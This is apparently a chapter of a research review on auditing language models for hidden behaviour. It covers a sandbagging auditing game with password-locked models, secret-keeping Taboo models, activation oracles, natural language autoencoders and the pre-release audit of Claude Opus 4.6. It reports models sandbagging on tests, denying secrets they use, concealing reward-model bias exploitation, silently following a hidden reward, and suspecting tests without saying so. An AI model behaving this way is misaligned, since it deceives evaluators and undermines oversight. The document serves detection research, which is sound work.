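Model diffing can show what fine-tuning changed, but not what pretraining stored, because subtracting one model from the other removes whatever they have in common. For example, if the weights linked Paris to France before fine-tuning and still do afterwards, the link does not appear in the difference.

The unlearning study recovered knowledge from pretraining, but the comparison found only the suppression. The knowledge was in the part of the model that had stayed the same, and Shone and Dunlap knew which answers to look for because they could ask the original model the same questions. With a password-locked model, a diff might likewise reveal the lock and perhaps how to remove it, but researchers would still have to test the model to learn which abilities the lock hid.

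If a model learned an ability or a false belief in pretraining and later training didn't change it, the earlier version has it too, so comparing the two won't reveal it. Researchers could instead compare the model with a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining, but the difference would reflect everything the model was trained on since, and even chat training is broad enough to leave little trace on unrelated text. Outside auditors also often lack access to earlier versions. Developers of open models may publish a base model along with the chat version, but companies that keep their weights private usually publish neither.

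A model can sometimes be compared with an unrelated model instead of an earlier version of itself. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which have different developers and architectures. They found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, they found a mechanism in GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Steering with these features changed the models' answers accordingly, for example by turning censorship on and off in Qwen.

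Such a comparison can reveal something that only one model acquired in pretraining, although it can't show whether the difference came from pretraining or later training. It still can't reveal knowledge that both models have, and two models trained on much of the same internet text will share most of their facts, such as that Paris is in France.

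## Audits that tried several methods on the same model

In most of the experiments so far, researchers tested one kind of method and already knew what the model was hiding. In an audit, the investigators don't know the answer, and they can try several methods on the same model. They also have to decide which results to believe when the methods disagree.

### The sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic ran in 2025. A red team prepared five models, of which two were password-locked on some of the tests and three were benign. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. It received the models' weights, their test transcripts and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that it knew to be benign. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90%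 or more for each sandbagging model and at 50% or less for each benign one, and give readable evidence for its accusations.

The red team had made both sandbagging models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by training them to imitate the outputs of the small Llama model. Cedar imitated the small model on many kinds of task, while Oak did so only on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find hidden text by breaking into a practice system. The red team also gave some of the models harmless but odd habits to cause false alarms.

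In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and train probes, but it couldn't train the models. In phase two, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train them. The table shows how likely the team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
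| Oak | Sandbagging on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | The small Llama model, padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in phase one and two in phase two. Coin tosses would get two and a half right on average. Even the correct verdict on Oak in phase one was partly luck, because the team was most suspicious of Oak's results on a set of reasoning tasks where Oak wasn't sandbagging. The team also concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

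The team would have done somewhat better in phase one if it had trusted its probes. To train them, the team told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, gave it statements about the world, and fitted a linear probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. Cedar's probe scores were high on many of the tests, more consistently than any other model's. After the game, the researchers found that Cedar's scores fell when they supplied the password, even when they compared only questions with the same outcome, right or wrong.

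During the game, however, the blue team couldn't confirm that a high score meant deception. The odd habits falsely triggered the probes on some models, and Oak's probe scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password. So the team relied mostly on prompts and transcripts. Mallen and colleagues could check their probes against the correct answers to Bob's questions, but an auditor has no such answers.

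In phase two, the team took one transcript of a Claude model solving a test problem and fine-tuned the audited model on it for many passes. Cedar's scores rose strongly on the tests where it had been sandbagging, and always exceeded its scores with the password. The team ran out of time to train Oak on a capture-the-flag transcript, but when the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. A single correct demonstration of the right task was therefore enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models.

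Demonstrations of other tasks worked only on Cedar. A transcript of a difficult science question raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points. Transcripts of other tasks did not raise Oak's score, so the team reclassified Oak as benign. The Oak result fits Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that demonstrations from a subject where a model isn't locked do little to unlock other subjects. A tester who doesn't know which ability is hidden would have to train the model on every kind of task separately.

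### Why removal is easier than detection

Fine-tuning also improved some of the benign models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and so did the small Llama model on some of the reasoning tasks. One demonstration raised most models to nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could learn the winning moves from the demonstration and copy them.

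The size of the improvement can also mislead. Oak gained 35 points from the demonstration but only 13 from its password, so much of the gain may have been unrelated to the lock. The team also kept whichever training pass gave the highest test score, which favours lucky results and so tends to exaggerate the improvement of every model, benign or not.

To detect sandbagging, an auditor has to choose a threshold for how large an improvement is suspicious. If it is too low, they will flag benign models that needed some help with the task, and if it is too high, they will miss models that were sandbagging only a little. Someone who only wants to remove underperformance doesn't need a threshold. They can give every model a demonstration and use the better score, whether the model was hiding an ability, misunderstood the format or had never seen a good example. The only downside of a false alarm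 is then some unnecessary training.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* recommends that developers train models on the tasks they will be tested on, at least in the short term. This training gives a better estimate of what a model can do, but it doesn't show whether the model was concealing anything, which developers would still need to know if the model might behave deceptively elsewhere.

The researchers also tried to disrupt the locks by adding random noise to the weights. On tasks where a model was sandbagging, its best score with noise averaged 1.09 times its normal score, compared with 1.04 times on tasks where it performed well. The difference was statistically significant but far too small and inconsistent to classify a single model. Cedar often improved with noise even after the researchers supplied the password.

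### Secrets that a model uses but denies

*Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* compares methods that don't change the audited model's weights, using three kinds of model organism. The Taboo models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never say it. Their training data contained only hints, so they had to infer the word. A second model follows instructions written in Base64, which represents text as an unreadable string of characters, and won't reveal their content. The third kind answers every question as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.

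The auditor, a smaller language model, received one of the audited model's answers and the result of one method, then guessed the secret. It got one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction.

Some of the methods are black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. In one, the auditor starts the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and lets the model continue. In another, the model writes the user's next message, since it may have learned to keep the secret only in its role as an assistant. The internal methods read activations from a middle layer. One, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to these activations and lists the most likely words. Another lists the most informative features from a sparse autoencoder.

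| Secret | Ordinary conversation | Direct questions about the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Word | Internal methods generally helped | Nearly every method failed |
| Encoded instruction | Internal methods generally helped | Black-box methods that write part of the text for the model did best, with over 90% success |
| User's gender | Internal methods generally helped | The same black-box methods did best, with over 90% success |

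The study used only internal methods on the ordinary conversations. As a control, it extracted the same information from the models before they had learned their secrets. That information didn't help the auditor, except a little with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode.

On direct questions, the internal methods still helped somewhat with the instruction and the gender. They did worse than the black-box methods because a model can refuse such a question without using its secret, which is then in the weights but often not in the activations. Starting the model's reply for it can make it recall the secret, and this requires no access to the model's internals.

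According to the abstract, the black-box methods that start a text for the model worked best in all settings, but on direct questions they mostly failed with the Taboo models too. Fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the specific English word. Success improved notably when the researchers also asked for the word in another language. The model could therefore still express the secret in a form its training hadn't covered.

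An earlier version of the study overstated how well the internal methods worked. The training data for the Taboo and gender models contained no unrelated conversations, so the models' activations were always biased towards the secret, like those of the narrowly fine-tuned models that Minder and colleagues studied. The researchers then retrained the models with ten unrelated examples for every one that taught the secret.

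The results may also understate how easily an ordinary conversation could reveal these secrets. The auditor saw only one exchange at a time. A person who could ask several questions might guess the word from the hints or notice what the model assumed about the user.

### Activation oracles and their blind spots

The logit lens gives an auditor a list of words to interpret. An activation oracle, which builds on Pan and colleagues' method, instead answers questions in sentences. It is usually a copy of the model under study with an added LoRA update. To use it, a researcher:

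1. runs the model under study on a text and records one activation vector per token at a chosen layer;
2. gives the oracle a question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?", together with one placeholder token for each recorded vector;
3. adds the recorded vectors to the oracle's own activations at those placeholders;
4. lets the oracle write its answer.

During training, the researcher asks questions with known answers, such as answers set by an instruction in the original prompt, and adjusts the LoRA update to make the right answers more likely.

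Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested oracles on new Taboo models built from Qwen3-8B, using five secret words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book"). Surprisingly, the oracle trained on a secret-keeping model's own activations was the worst at reading that model. The table shows the results for models that give helpful hints and were fine-tuned without unrelated conversations.

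| The oracle trained on activations from | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

All the oracles did worse on models trained to refuse questions about the word, and the differences between them were smaller.

The oracle had apparently learned to leave out one particular word. Bersia and Gaintseva trained a model to keep both "leaf" and "moon" secret. The oracle that had trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while the "moon" oracle did the reverse. The first oracle probably learned to ignore "leaf" because the word influenced all the activations it trained on but was never the answer to a training question.

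The oracle received the information, so the failure was in how it turned that information into an answer. When the model under study was giving hints, a linear probe on the oracle's last layers could still identify the secret word 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 partly restored its ability to name the word.

Bersia and Gaintseva also trained linear probes on the secret-keeping models' activations to identify which of the five words a model was hiding, or whether it was the original model. The probes were right 98.3% to 99.7% of the time, depending on the layer, even when the prompt was unrelated to the secret, as in "What is 15 times 27?" On these prompts, even the oracle trained on the original model didn't have the right word among its most likely answers. In the best case, the output layer typically ranked the word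 451st.

The probes may have learned to recognise each model by some trace of its fine-tuning other than the secret word, because their training and test examples came from the same 20 models. Bersia and Gaintseva point this out and don't claim that the models were using their secret words to do arithmetic. They found that probes trained on models from one fine-tuning recipe worked on models from another, which suggests that what the probes detected does depend on the word, but they didn't include the off-topic prompts in that test.

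The oracles missed the word mainly when the models were giving hints, thinking about the word, resisting questions about it or producing a fixed reply. The off-topic prompts were a control, on which a correct answer might have meant that the oracle was guessing. So the experiment gives good evidence that an oracle can miss a word that is present in the activations, but weaker evidence about what the activations contain when the model is doing something unrelated.

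### Natural language autoencoders

An activation oracle can be trained only on questions with known answers, and each question may suggest what to look for. A natural language autoencoder avoids both problems. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they are studying (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector into text, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a vector.

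Each training step has four parts:

1. The original model processes a text, and the researchers record the vector h at one token in a chosen layer.
2. The verbaliser receives h in place of a token's usual vector, along with a fixed instruction, and writes a description z of less than 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads only z and produces a vector ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error |h − ĥ|². It also adjusts the verbaliser, by reinforcement learning, to make descriptions that led to small errors more likely.

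The measure of success is the share of variance that the reconstruction explains:

share explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If the vectors have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

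A description can lower the reconstruction error without being true or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into gibberish while the reconstructions got better. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on ordinary summaries of the text up to the chosen token. During reinforcement learning, they add a penalty that helps keep the descriptions readable.

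Most of the information in the descriptions must be in their ordinary meaning, because paraphrasing them, changing the order of their points or translating them into French had only a small effect on the reconstruction. If the two copies had developed a private code hidden in normal-looking sentences, rewording should have made the reconstruction much worse.

But many statements in the descriptions are false. For example, a text about Korean historical records was described as mentioning a particular chronicle, which it didn't. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly constant during training. Claims about general themes were more often correct than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the text, so they have no similar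 error rate for claims about what the model is thinking.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

The descriptions can be wrong, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use them mainly to form hypotheses, which they then check in other ways. They did this in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered an English message in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began. They mentioned it even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples had a prompt translated into English but a response left in the original language. Reading the activations helped them later find such examples in the training data.

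In another case, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. To check this, the researchers traced which sparse autoencoder features had influenced the reported number. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

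Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited a description to see whether the model's behaviour changed. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions at the start of the prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at the end of the formula, then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations made it give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. This is evidence that the model uses the information in the description, not just that its activations contain it.

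It was harder to check whether the model had recognised that it was being tested, since nobody can observe this directly. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if any description referred to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses were test-aware by this measure. On seven of those ten, the model never said that it suspected a test. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions were counted as test-aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

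The researchers then tried to change how likely the model was to suspect a test. Adding an activation direction associated with being tested raised the count on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the count. Making the prompts more realistic did not raise the count on any of 11 evaluations, though some of the reductions were small enough to be due to chance.

These checks support using the count to compare situations, but not to estimate how often the model suspects a test. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed fewer test-aware responses than the model's own words did. A sample of 50 tokens can easily miss the part of a long response where the model mentions a test.

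### Where a reader's answers come from

When a language model is used to read activations, the answer may already be in its own weights, or it may recover the prompt from the activations and work out the answer from that. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* tests both possibilities. Privileged information here means information that can be obtained only by looking inside a model.

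The first test used factual questions from earlier evaluations of such readers, such as what currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, Pan and colleagues' method averaged 64% over six sets of questions, and the same model scored just as well when given the original text instead of the activations. Ministral 8B did better with the text alone, scoring 68% compared with 61%. These questions therefore can't show that the reader learned anything from the activations that it couldn't have got from the prompt.

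The second test used facts that the reader couldn't have learned in its own training. The researchers fine-tuned a model on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and sports, then gave the reader the model's activations and asked it about those people. The reader got none of the answers right. They then used a larger set of people with at most ten possible answers per question, so that they could also train a linear probe. The probe was right 25% of the time on people left out of its training data, compared with 10% for guessing, while the reader still scored zero.

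The paper's explanation that readers often draw on their own knowledge may account for the first result with the invented people, but it can't fully explain the second. The researchers had also trained the reader on biographies from the larger set before comparing it with the probe, and the reader still failed. It may have been unable to recall these facts when answering questions, as happened with some of Allen-Zhu and Li's models.

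Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model with access to the whole prompt would probably do well on their tests of the descriptions. They suggest that a verbaliser is less likely to work out an answer itself because it receives only one vector and no question that might suggest what to say. This is reasonable, but they haven't measured how much difference these limits make.

Results from the Taboo models address this more directly. In one of Bersia and Gaintseva's conditions, all the models had to give the same neutral responses, such as "I understand." The oracle trained on the original Qwen model had never learned their secret words, and neither the prompt nor the response contained a hint. It still did well at identifying the words of the models that hadn't been trained to refuse, so the information must have come from the Taboo models' activations.

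So a reader can sometimes recover privileged information, at least when narrow fine-tuning has biased a model's activations towards a single word. It may be much harder to recover one of many facts about invented people, which the model uses only when asked about that person.

### A planted objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested natural language autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a known hidden objective, taken from an earlier audit. Training on synthetic documents had taught it about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. The study listed 52 supposed biases in these models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

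An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models. The agent could do this using only the autoencoder and talking to the model. In a typical successful audit, it noticed the chocolate in a recipe, looked at the autoencoder's descriptions and found references to known reward-model biases. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text didn't reliably help. Agents that could search the pretraining data did well without either autoencoder, since a search for "reward model" found the synthetic documents almost immediately.

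The text used to train the natural language autoencoder didn't include those documents, but the verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained the fictional study. When it names the study, it may be translating the activation, or it may be recalling the study from its own weights because the activation represents chocolate or a recipe.

An auditor who wants to know whether the audited model has learned about the study can use the result even if the verbaliser didn't translate the activation, because the verbaliser got this knowledge from the audited model's weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as latent knowledge that training the autoencoder elicited from the model. But the verbaliser must have translated the activation for the result to show that the model was using the study when it wrote the recipe.

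Some evidence suggests that the activations matter. Explanations from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias. Those from autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the general idea. All the autoencoders started with the same knowledge in their weights, so the choice of layer must have affected their explanations. A further test would be to give the successful verbaliser activations from an ordinary copy of Haiku 3.5 that had written a recipe with chocolate. If the explanation still mentioned the Oxford study, that knowledge probably came from the verbaliser's own weights.

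### Few models and mostly planted secrets

The sandbagging game's most encouraging result comes from two models. If the two were a random sample, a method that worked on only 22% of sandbagging models would have about a 5% chance of working on both. They were not a random sample, because the red team designed them to differ from each other, though both came from the same original model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* gives no general detection rates, because the exercise used only ten models, including those in a practice round, and one blue team. Bersia and Gaintseva's experiments also depend on a single original model.

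Nearly all the secrets in these audits were created by fine-tuning or targeted further training. The models in *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* learned theirs in a single round of supervised fine-tuning. A secret learned over a longer process with several kinds of training might be spread more widely through the model and harder to read. The sandbagging models were trained directly on when to underperform, so they didn't have to reason about it. A model that decided when to underperform by reasoning might leave more evidence in its written reasoning or its activations, but it might also adapt to attempts to elicit its abilities.

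The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is the main exception, because nobody had planted the behaviours the researchers investigated. But the faulty training examples confirmed only one hypothesis about one behaviour, and nobody knows how many other behaviours the descriptions missed.
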